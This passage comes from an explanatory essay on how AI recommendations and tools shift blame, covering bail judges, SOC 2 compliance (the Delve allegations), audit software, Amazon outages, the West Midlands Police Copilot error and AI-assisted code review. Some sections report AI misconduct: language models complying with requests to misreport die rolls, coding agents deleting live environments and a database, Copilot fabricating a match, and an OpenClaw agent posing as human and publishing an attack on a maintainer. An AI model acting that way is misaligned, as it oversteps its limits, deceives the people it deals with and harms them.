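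A simplified version of Albright's model shows how a recommendation could affect this choice. Suppose that requiring money always keeps the defendant in jail. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant would commit misconduct if released, *D* the cost to the judge of detaining someone, and *M* the cost to the judge of a visible mistake. Detaining costs *D*, and releasing costs *p* × *M* on average. The judge therefore releases the defendant when

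*p* < *D* / *M*

Suppose a judge faces a penalty of 1 for detaining someone and 4 for a visible mistake (both numbers are invented). The judge releases anyone whose risk is below 0.25. If the judge expects a quarter of the blame for a visible mistake to fall on the recommendation, that penalty drops to 3 and the release threshold rises to 0.33.

A defendant with a 30% risk falls between the two thresholds. Before the recommendation, the expected cost of release is 1.2, which is more than the cost of detention, so the defendant stays in jail. After the recommendation, it is 0.9, so the same defendant with the same predicted risk goes home.

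The same reasoning can make judges harsher. If the software recommends detention, and overruling it would raise the penalty for a visible mistake from 4 to 5, the threshold falls to 0.20. Albright mentions a school therapist who wondered how anyone could release a person a program had labeled high risk.

Albright observed bail decisions, not judges' worries about their reputations, so it is an inference that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges might have become more lenient out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing with the recommendation was easier than giving a reason for rejecting it. Some may have followed it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

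It's also unclear how much of the effect came from software. The legislature decided that moderate-risk defendants should go free, and the checklist only identified who they were. Albright told McKay that some of the blame may "go to the legislature, which established the recommendation." In another of Albright's examples, judges in New York City said that they had released people only because the law forced them to, which a judge can say without any algorithm. Kentucky is therefore stronger evidence that official recommendations change decisions than that a machine's approval gives people special protection from blame.

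### What judges do before elections, and what they admit

If judges want protection from blame, they should want it most when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were running again became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny didn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

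In the model, an election makes visible mistakes more damaging to judges and lowers the level of risk they will accept when releasing a defendant. But judges who feared voters might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The finding is therefore good evidence that judges fear blame, but weaker evidence that they use the algorithm to escape it.

Interviews come closer to showing the motive. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and observed about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall described citing the risk score when a victim wanted a defendant locked up: "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification." Hall was describing an attempt to use the score as a shield against blame, but the remark doesn't show how often judges do this or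 whether the victim accepted the explanation.

Judges also cited the scores selectively. Many began hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral reason. In one hearing, a public defender argued for release because the defendant had a low score. The judge interrupted and ordered detention because the defendant had allegedly used a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

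Esthappan found that judges took a political risk when they released someone against a score, but faced no political consequence for being harsher than the score suggested. Albright cites a similar case, in which a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail hadn't matched the risk assessment. Judges can therefore use a low score to defend an unpopular release, but ignore the same score when they would rather detain someone.

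### Vague instructions and a clear conscience

People may also use machines to avoid blaming themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. A person who rolled a two could earn an extra four cents by claiming a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the machine its instructions:

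| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved much the same. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Turning a dial toward profit feels better than typing "if I roll a one, report a six," even though participants can guess what the machine will do.

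The vagueness of an instruction may matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a person. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about paying tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Nobody tested a human equivalent of the dial, such as telling an employee to make more money and not asking how.

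A larger difference appeared in how agents responded to the instructions. Human agents complied with only about 25–40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models in the study, all since superseded, complied with about 60–95%. Explicitly telling the models not to misreport reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

This matters if the lender's manager is dishonest and wants to stop lending to the self-employed. If the manager told forty loan officers to refuse these applicants, some would probably object, and one might complain to the regulator. The manager can avoid giving that instruction by buying a tool that treats a blank box as zero. The manager may even come to believe that the refusals are just good risk management.

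### Can people rely on a shield that doesn't work?

Decision-makers don't always use the protection available to them. In the puzzle experiment, 56.2% of people delegated when the substitute was an algorithm and 46.1% when it was a human, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.28). They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Leib and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to algorithmic advice.

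Judges may be making the opposite mistake. If Albright is right, Kentucky judges became more lenient because they expected a recommendation to protect them, but the people whom Ozer and colleagues surveyed gave judges no such protection. In the earlier example, the judge releases the defendant with a 30% risk, believing that the penalty for a visible mistake has fallen to 3. If it is still 4, the expected penalty for release is 1.2, and the judge would have been safer requiring money. The judge might not discover this for years, since most releases never cause a scandal.

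This mistake helps the defendant, but a similar one could hurt other defendants. Suppose the software recommends detaining someone with a 22% risk, and the judge wrongly believes that overruling it would raise the penalty for a mistaken release from 4 to 5. The judge then detains a person they would otherwise have released. In both cases, the recommendation changes the decision even though it doesn't affect how much anyone will actually blame the judge.

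On the other hand, judges may have a better sense of how the public will react than a survey can provide. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed worried specifically about appearing in the local newspaper. An editor who learns that a judge followed the official recommendation might decide there is no story, and then the public never gets a chance to blame anyone. A survey can't detect this protection if respondents are told about a pedestrian's death and then asked who was at fault. Also, no law backed the algorithm in the survey, whereas Kentucky judges could point to the legislature.

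To find out who is right, researchers would have to ask judges how much blame they expect, and then measure how local editors, victims and voters respond to the same decisions. None of these studies did both. If judges were overestimating their protection from blame, a court could change their decisions by showing them the results, without changing the software.

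## What is a compliance certificate worth when software prepares it?

A judge who follows a recommendation at least hears something about the defendant, but a company buying a service from another often sees only a document in which someone vouches for the seller. Software now helps prepare many of these documents.

A common American example is the SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and a control is a routine measure against a risk, such as closing the account of an employee who leaves. Certified public accountants (CPAs) evaluate the controls that cloud providers, payroll processors and similar companies have over customer data (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). In *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*, Wisnieski (2026) calls the result an attestation, which is more accurate than "certificate," the word people often use. An attestation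 is a signed professional statement that someone has examined something and found that it meets a standard.

### How a SOC 2 report comes about

Suppose the invented lender asks its scoring vendor for a SOC 2 report before sending over any applicants' data. The vendor would get one roughly as follows:

1. The vendor's managers describe their system and list its controls. One control is that staff close a departing employee's account within a day.
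2. The vendor collects evidence over several months, such as a list of people who left and the dates on which their accounts closed.
3. An independent CPA decides what to test, tests it, and writes down the result for each control.
4. The managers sign a statement that their description is accurate.
5. The CPA signs an opinion, and the vendor sends the whole report to the lender.

This is a Type II report, which covers how the controls worked over a period. A Type I report covers only their design on a single date.

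Compliance platforms have taken over much of the paperwork, but each step still contains a question that somebody has to think about:

| Step | What software can do | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | Supply standard policies and a list of controls | Whether they are true of this company |
| Collecting evidence | Copy settings and staff lists from connected systems | Whether the evidence is genuine and complete |
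| Testing | Compare every record with a rule | Which tests to run, and what an exception means |
| Forming an opinion | Lay out a draft | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Relying on the report | Answer a buyer's security questionnaire | Whether the report covers the risk that worries the buyer |

The last question is easy to forget. A SOC 2 report always covers security, but it covers other matters, such as whether the system processes data correctly, only if the company asks. The lender's vendor could therefore have earned an accurate report on its security while its software still treated a blank box as zero.

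### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells one of these platforms. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it after dropping out of MIT in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a Delve customer, accused the company of faking compliance. The post, *Delve* (2026), relied mainly on a spreadsheet that had become public the previous December and linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik acknowledged that human error had exposed a document containing such links, but called the accusations false.

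According to the post, 493 of 494 SOC 2 files contained the same sentence about software that scans employees' devices. That figure doesn't measure how similar the reports are as a whole. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* attributes overlapping language to customers adopting a fixed set of controls based on published standards, which it says most compliance platforms allow. This explains overlap in the description of a system fairly well.

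That answer is weaker for test results, which should depend on what the auditor found. DeepDelver alleges that all 259 Type II reports had identical tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor supposedly could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 600,000. Each report also gave "there no security incidents" as the reason another test was not done, with the same word missing.

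DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's tests and final conclusion before the customer had supplied a description, diagram or signature. DeepDelver was unsure who to blame for another report, which had the same tests and results as everyone else's even though the customer had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own security.

On this account, the auditors were rubber-stamping reports. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found only one difference, a digital signature. Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's license number. A director of a certification firm reportedly offered to arrange a SOC 2 report and a second security certificate for less than $2,000 in total, which would not pay for many hours of an accountant's time.

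Delve denies all of this. It says that it gives customers a draft to edit, that licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and that only those auditors issue final reports. It also says that the auditors supplied the templates, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are starting points that customers must review and correct.

The auditors' working papers would probably settle the matter. If they contain different evidence for each client, with notes by someone who examined it, a conclusion in a draft may have been only a placeholder. If the files are empty or identical, Delve's distinction between a draft and a final report doesn't help its defense much. DeepDelver, an unhappy customer whose identity nobody can check, had the drafts and some final reports but not the working papers. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven, and no court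 or licensing board appears to have ruled on them.

The commercial consequences came faster. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Kocalar called this "parting ways". The founders described the posts as a "coordinated smear campaign". Delve offered its customers free new audits and security tests, and promised to label its templates more clearly. One customer, Context AI, told reporters that it had moved to a rival platform and hired another firm to audit it again, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*.

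### What the accountants' institute did

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's national body, was already worried some weeks before the Delve story. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy on 1 February 2026, warned accountants that they could be liable for a vendor's false claims about their work if they had endorsed those claims, even by staying silent.

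Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published on 6 April, deals with contracts between auditors and companies that sell compliance tools. It names no company. Much of it concerns ways in which a tool seller can end up controlling an auditor who is supposed to be independent:

- The seller sends the auditor most of its clients, so the auditor can't afford to annoy the seller.
- The seller bundles the audit with its software and sets the audit fee.
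- The seller sets a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The auditor has to pay the seller to see the evidence.
- The seller promises customers a "100% pass rate".

An auditor who can't remove a serious threat of this kind must decline the work or stop it. DeepDelver says that Delve told customers it had never failed an audit. That record, if true, could have an innocent explanation, since a platform might send clients to the auditor only once they are ready. But an auditor who depends on the same seller for the next hundred clients has a reason to avoid failing one.

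AICPA also changed its instructions for peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other accounting firms. Identical reports are hard for a buyer to detect, because each may be well written and plausible, and the buyer has only one. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may now pick several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. They check whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same. If the work fails to meet professional standards, the firm may get a poor review and have to let an outsider inspect its reports.

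This is a sensible response to the problem DeepDelver described, but it is aimed at accounting firms and gives AICPA no power over a software company. Scape, a Delve customer, also used peer review as reassurance, pointing out in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its auditor, one of the firms DeepDelver accuses, was peer-reviewed. Scape still ordered a fresh review from another auditor. Oliver, a CPA, writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight "hasn't kept pace" with the market for quick certifications, whether or not the allegations are accurate.

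### Why certificates make good shields

An honest SOC 2 report should make it harder to avoid accountability, because a licensed professional has recorded what they tested and found, and a state board of accountancy can ask to see the file. Some countries go further and require the audit partner to sign by name. Nobody vouched for the lender's scoring software in this way.

Problems begin when people treat a signature as a reason not to check. Suppose a careless version of the lender's vendor leaks applicants' data. The lender's purchasing manager can say that the vendor had a clean report, and the auditor can say that the vendor's managers vouched for the description. Those managers can say that the platform marked every task complete, and the platform's owner can reply that it only supplied templates and that the auditor issued the opinion. That reply is close to what Delve says in public,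 and it may correctly describe who was supposed to do what, but an applicant would still have four organizations to question.

Staff at DeepDelver's own company accepted standard policies that they knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. Delve's questionnaire tool later gave potential buyers answers describing security tests that had never taken place. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes. The company may well have been deceived about the audit, but it knew it had not done the tests.

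In DeepDelver's experience, few people read these reports closely. Quite a few large buyers ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked for the underlying security test or risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost deals because it had nothing honest to send. This is one customer's anecdote, but *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, similarly warns companies against using a SOC 2 report as a "check-the-box" exercise.

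Box-ticking can make sense for the person who does it. Suppose 80 of 100 vendors have adequate security. A careful auditor passes 76 of those 80 and mistakenly passes 4 of the other 20. A buyer who insists on a clean report then chooses among the 80 vendors that passed, 95% of which are adequate. If the auditor passes everyone, the buyer chooses among all 100, of which 80% are adequate, the same as with no audit.

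The second auditor passes everyone, so its report provides no information about a company's security. The report may still be worth a lot to a purchasing manager who has to explain a leak to the board, because it proves that the manager followed the policy. It keeps this value only until the board learns that the auditor never fails anyone. That may be why Delve's customers reacted so quickly to the allegations. Their security hadn't changed, but their old reports would no longer satisfy anyone who asked.

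### Automated tools in financial audits

An audit of a company's accounts also ends in a signed opinion that strangers rely on. The auditor is the main user of the software here, and the question is whether they know how well it works.

In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest audit firms certify automated tools before staff use them to assess risks and obtain audit evidence (*Thematic Review*, 2025). An audit team will usually assume that a certified tool works, so the firm's internal certificate becomes one more approval for people to rely on.

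The FRC found that none of six firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars) had formally monitored how AI tools affected audit quality, as Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reported. The finding doesn't show that the tools made audits worse, and the FRC (2025) said when announcing its first guidance on AI that they had "significant potential to enhance audit quality". But without measurements, a firm can't show whether the tools have improved its audits.

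A firm could test a tool by running it on old audits where a serious error came to light later, and comparing what it catches with what the original team caught. This would be difficult because many missed errors never come to light and so can't be part of the test. According to caalley, a news site for Indian accountants, the FRC encouraged firms to define their own measures and noted that firms had begun to modernize their oversight since the review started.

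The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI, which produces text, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps of a task by itself. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the international accountants' body ACCA, describes worked examples such as summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts to test a company's revenue. Auditors use professional judgment to decide how much checking a tool needs, depending on what they use it for. ACCA reminds firms that they are as accountable as before for the tools they deploy and the quality of their audits.

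The rule makes clear who must answer for an error, but it doesn't ensure that they can explain it. If a summary leaves out the one meeting at which directors discussed a lawsuit, a partner who tested the tool on similar minutes can explain how often it omits things and why the risk seemed acceptable, while one who knows only that the firm certified the tool can explain very little.

### The case for checking everything

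The best argument for automated testing is that people usually check only a sample. Suppose 400 employees leave a company in a year and 8 of them can still log in. An auditor who picks 25 leavers at random has about a 59% chance of missing all 8. Checking 60 reduces that chance to about 27% but takes more than twice as long. A program that compares the full list of leavers with the full list of active accounts will find all 8 in seconds and can run every night.

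Compliance software can check every file, a large advantage over sampling that skeptics should concede. Sampling can also produce undeserved approval, because an auditor who happens to draw 25 clean files can sign in good conscience. Software also records each comparison, so a later investigator can repeat it.

But the program finds all 8 only if both lists are complete. If contractors aren't on the staff list, it will check everyone on the list but no contractors. A person working through a small sample might notice a strange name in the building's visitor log and start asking about contractors, although many auditors wouldn't. The program also can't determine whether an account stayed open for three days because of a serious lapse or because a payroll clerk was finishing a handover.

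Complete coverage also does not help if the rule is wrong, as it was in Robodebt. The lender's compliance program covers every refusal and could have compared refusal rates by type of employment, but somebody would have had to think of that test and ask for it.

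## Who is blamed when language models do the work?

A compliance program checks records against a rule that somebody wrote. A language model, which generates text or computer code on request, can write the report or the program itself, and another model can review it. When the work fails, a manager could say that the model had approved it. In the best-known incidents of late 2025 and early 2026, however, Amazon insisted that its AI tool was not at fault, and the head of a British police force told Parliament that the force hadn't used AI.

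### Amazon clears its coding agent

In December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to a tool for tracking their costs. Two months later, according to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and started when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

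Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption had affected one service in one region, and no customer had asked about it. The company called AI's involvement a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual command. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes a statement in which AWS said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected."

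Amazon blamed an engineer and cleared the system, which is the reverse of the accountability shield. The engineer's position resembles a moral crumple zone, although Amazon's post didn't name anyone.

Amazon had a commercial reason not to blame Kiro, since it sells subscriptions to the tool. According to Engadget, its leaders had also set a goal for 80% of employees to use it weekly and were tracking adoption closely. The invented lender could blame its scoring software with little harm to itself because another company made it, but a company that blames a tool it both makes and uses would be publicizing faults in its own product.

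Still, Amazon's explanation has some merit. Software can't answer to a forum, so an account that ends with a human choice is at least the right kind. The access settings were also a real weakness that a careless person could have exposed. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. Both points are true, but neither shows whether the agent made an interruption more likely. To show that, Amazon would have to compare how often changes break something with and without an agent. The Decoder reported Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the company's blog post on the incident gave no rates.

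The weakest part of the explanation is the word "user". Employees said Amazon's AI tools get the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. Someone at Amazon was responsible for those rules, and it probably wasn't one of those engineers. Amazon's remedy also suggests that the problem was in the rules. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access," which means a colleague must check before anyone can change a live system. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

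### The March outages

A second dispute followed in March 2026. Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal meeting's briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents".

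Somebody deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites CNBC for this, while Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. The deletion could have been an attempt to protect the tools, or an ordinary correction if the person who drafted the note had assumed that AI was involved and the incident reports then showed otherwise. An outsider would need those reports to know which.

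Amazon said in a post that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki." Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have.

This is a strained use of "cause". The wiki was out of date, the tool turned it into bad advice, the engineer acted on the advice, and the system let the damage spread. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the incident or made it smaller. Amazon described the result as user error even though, by its own account, the engineer had done what a company tool recommended.

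The two sides also disagree about what changed afterward. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denied this. Roytburg cites CNBC's account of a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could have added checks there without a special rule for AI, so the denial and the note may both be accurate. But the two measures would affect accountability differently, because a senior sign-off would attach a second person's name to each change, while friction could just mean another automated test.

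### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, on the advice of West Midlands Police, a safety group run by Birmingham's city council banned supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa the following month. The police's report to the group referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened, according to Sky Sports.

The government's independent adviser on antisemitism pointed out the error to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, to explain it. Guildford blamed "social media scraping" at one point and "one individual doing one Google search" at another. Steerpike, a column in The Spectator, reports that Guildford also told MPs the force did not use AI.

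On 14 January 2026, about six weeks after first appearing before the committee, Guildford wrote to say that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Guildford had been told that it came from a Google search, and described the belief that it did as "honestly held". The police inspectorate, which the Home Secretary had asked to examine the ban, had already learned about Copilot from someone else. Commsrisk quotes the inspectorate's letter, in which another interviewee called the mistake "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a model's false but plausible statement.

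Neither the Google story nor the Copilot story would have excused the police. The force was responsible for the report however an officer had found the information, and anyone could have checked a football fixture in a minute or two. But a careless Google search was one person's mistake, while using Copilot raised harder questions about whether officers were allowed to use it and whether anyone above them knew. The police may therefore have found it more convenient, for a while, to deny that AI was involved than to blame it.

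Guildford's own defense rested on what colleagues had said, much as ministers in Robodebt relied on their departments. Guildford still retired on 16 January, two days after the letter, amid calls to resign or be dismissed.

According to Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, found that "confirmation bias" had influenced the police recommendation. A statement to the Commons, reproduced by Westminster Brief, says that the force overstated the threat from the visiting fans, understated the threat to them, and kept poor records. Copilot supplied false material to people who already seem to have favored the ban, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chief constable lost the job because of an AI error. A further human check, by a national football policing unit four days after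 the ban, also raised no problems.

The JC reports that Guildford's acting successor, Scott Green, paused the use of Copilot across the force and referred the matter to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police. Pausing Copilot removes one source of invented facts but doesn't address officers' failure to check convenient facts from other sources.

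Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the officer who ran the search did not become the public face of the failure. A parliamentary committee could summon the chief constable twice, and an inspectorate could interview other people and compare their answers. Without those interviews, the committee might still believe the Google story.

### An agent with no known operator

The MPs knew which organization to summon, but there was no known organization to summon after an incident with OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Nguyen and colleagues tried out their diagnostic questions.

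Someone had set up an OpenClaw agent that contributed to other people's software projects. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When one of the library's maintainers rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. All of this happened too fast for any human to step in. The agent had a blog and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and the social network X, and it passed as a human "scientific coding specialist". For over a week, nobody could identify the person running it.

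According to Nguyen and colleagues, the human-looking identity came from OpenClaw's default settings, so the operator may not have intended a disguise. The agent's default template includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. These appeared mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog and not to the maintainer's account or the original exchange, so readers who started from the blog saw only the agent's side of the dispute.

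In Bovens's terms, a forum had no actor it could call to account. The other candidates for blame were all less directly connected to the attack than the operator was. They included the company behind the underlying language model, the developers of any plugins, and OpenClaw's developers, whose license disclaims liability.

A person had installed the agent and could have stopped it, so this isn't quite the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The maintainer didn't know that person's name. Knowing it would not have answered every question, since Nguyen and colleagues say that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. But an operator can still explain what instructions the agent had, what it could publish without permission, and whether anybody was watching, and those answers are probably more useful for preventing another attack.

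### How incidents become public

We can't tell from these cases how often organizations blame a model, a person or nobody. Employees leaked Amazon's internal discussions to journalists. The police error came out because it was in a report about a controversial ban, and MPs kept asking questions. The maintainer wrote about the OpenClaw attack himself. A less dramatic mistake, in a company whose staff don't talk to reporters, would probably stay private.

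Some of the mistakes that stay private are serious. David Loker, a vice president at the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. Releasing it would have taken down the database. Nobody had to answer for the code in public because it did no harm.

Nolan also describes a user who accepted the blame at once. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent couldn't tell the live site from disposable copies, and it deleted the site's database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. His account of the error is good, but it was also easy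 to give, because he had made the relevant choices himself and apparently had no manager to satisfy.

None of these people or organizations publicly defended a decision by saying that a model had approved it, but that is weak evidence about what happens in private. An employee who tells a manager "the AI reviewed it and found nothing" leaves no public record unless the matter reaches a lawsuit or an inquiry. Lawyers who cite cases that a model invented are easier to count, because judges write about them in published decisions.

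Incident databases may make the record look firmer than it is. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes severe outages in Amazon's online store and AWS to code changes made with generative AI and to inadequate review of that code. Amazon denies most of this. AI software wrote the summary, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who counted such entries would partly be counting news stories.

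### When there is twice as much to approve

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying all the work at one company, including the work that never went wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

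He and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
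|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages are shares of a growing total, with roughly 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99.

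The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A silent approval isn't always a rubber stamp, because someone can read a short change carefully and have nothing to add, and nobody can tell the difference from a log of clicks. But the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals.

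The decline in human review affected the company's code in general, not AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

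Elsewhere, AI-written code does seem to get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for ordinary ones. Some of that drop could come from wordier code, which has more lines but no more to discuss.

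### Did less human review make the code worse?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than a new feature. If automated review had been letting through a lot of obviously broken code, these figures should have worsened.

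The researchers can't show that AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced. Automated review spread to all the developers at about the same time, so no group at the company kept the old system for comparison. A revert also happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents, and code that is hard to maintain.

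Measuring reverts as a share of pull requests also hides some of the added work, because the number of pull requests is growing. In estimates that follow the same developers over time, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while pull requests rose about 1.8-fold. The share fell, but someone still had more reverts to deal with.

The lender's faulty rule about blank boxes would count as a successful change in these statistics, because the software never crashed and for a year nobody at the lender had reason to ask for a revert.

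Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, which revert rates don't measure. When a colleague has read a change closely, at least two people can explain it after a failure. If an agent wrote the change and another program reviewed it, there may be nobody who can explain it, even though the author's name is still on it. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that they no longer really reviewed code, though this is one person's impression of one company.

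In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid, and 79% said they used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Both figures are self-reported. Reviewers can catch an AI's false alarms by checking its comments, but they have to read the code to catch problems it missed.

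The interviews suggest that people may turn to AI for review because pull requests are piling up. The survey offers little evidence that AI review then solves this problem, although it shows only correlations.

Managers at the company He and colleagues studied could see that the number of accepted changes had doubled, because that was the target they had chosen. They couldn't tell from that number who had read the code. The lender's executive had the same problem with the monthly pass.

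## Can an organization defend itself in law by pointing to the system?

Amazon and West Midlands Police had to explain themselves to journalists and MPs, who could embarrass them but not order them to pay anyone. Courts can order payment, so an organization has more to gain from persuading a judge that its software was to blame. Judges and legislators have mostly rejected this argument. The clearest exception is an Australian tax case, which the government won by arguing that nobody had made a decision.

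### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. A chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied after flying, but Air Canada turned him down. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had supplied the link.

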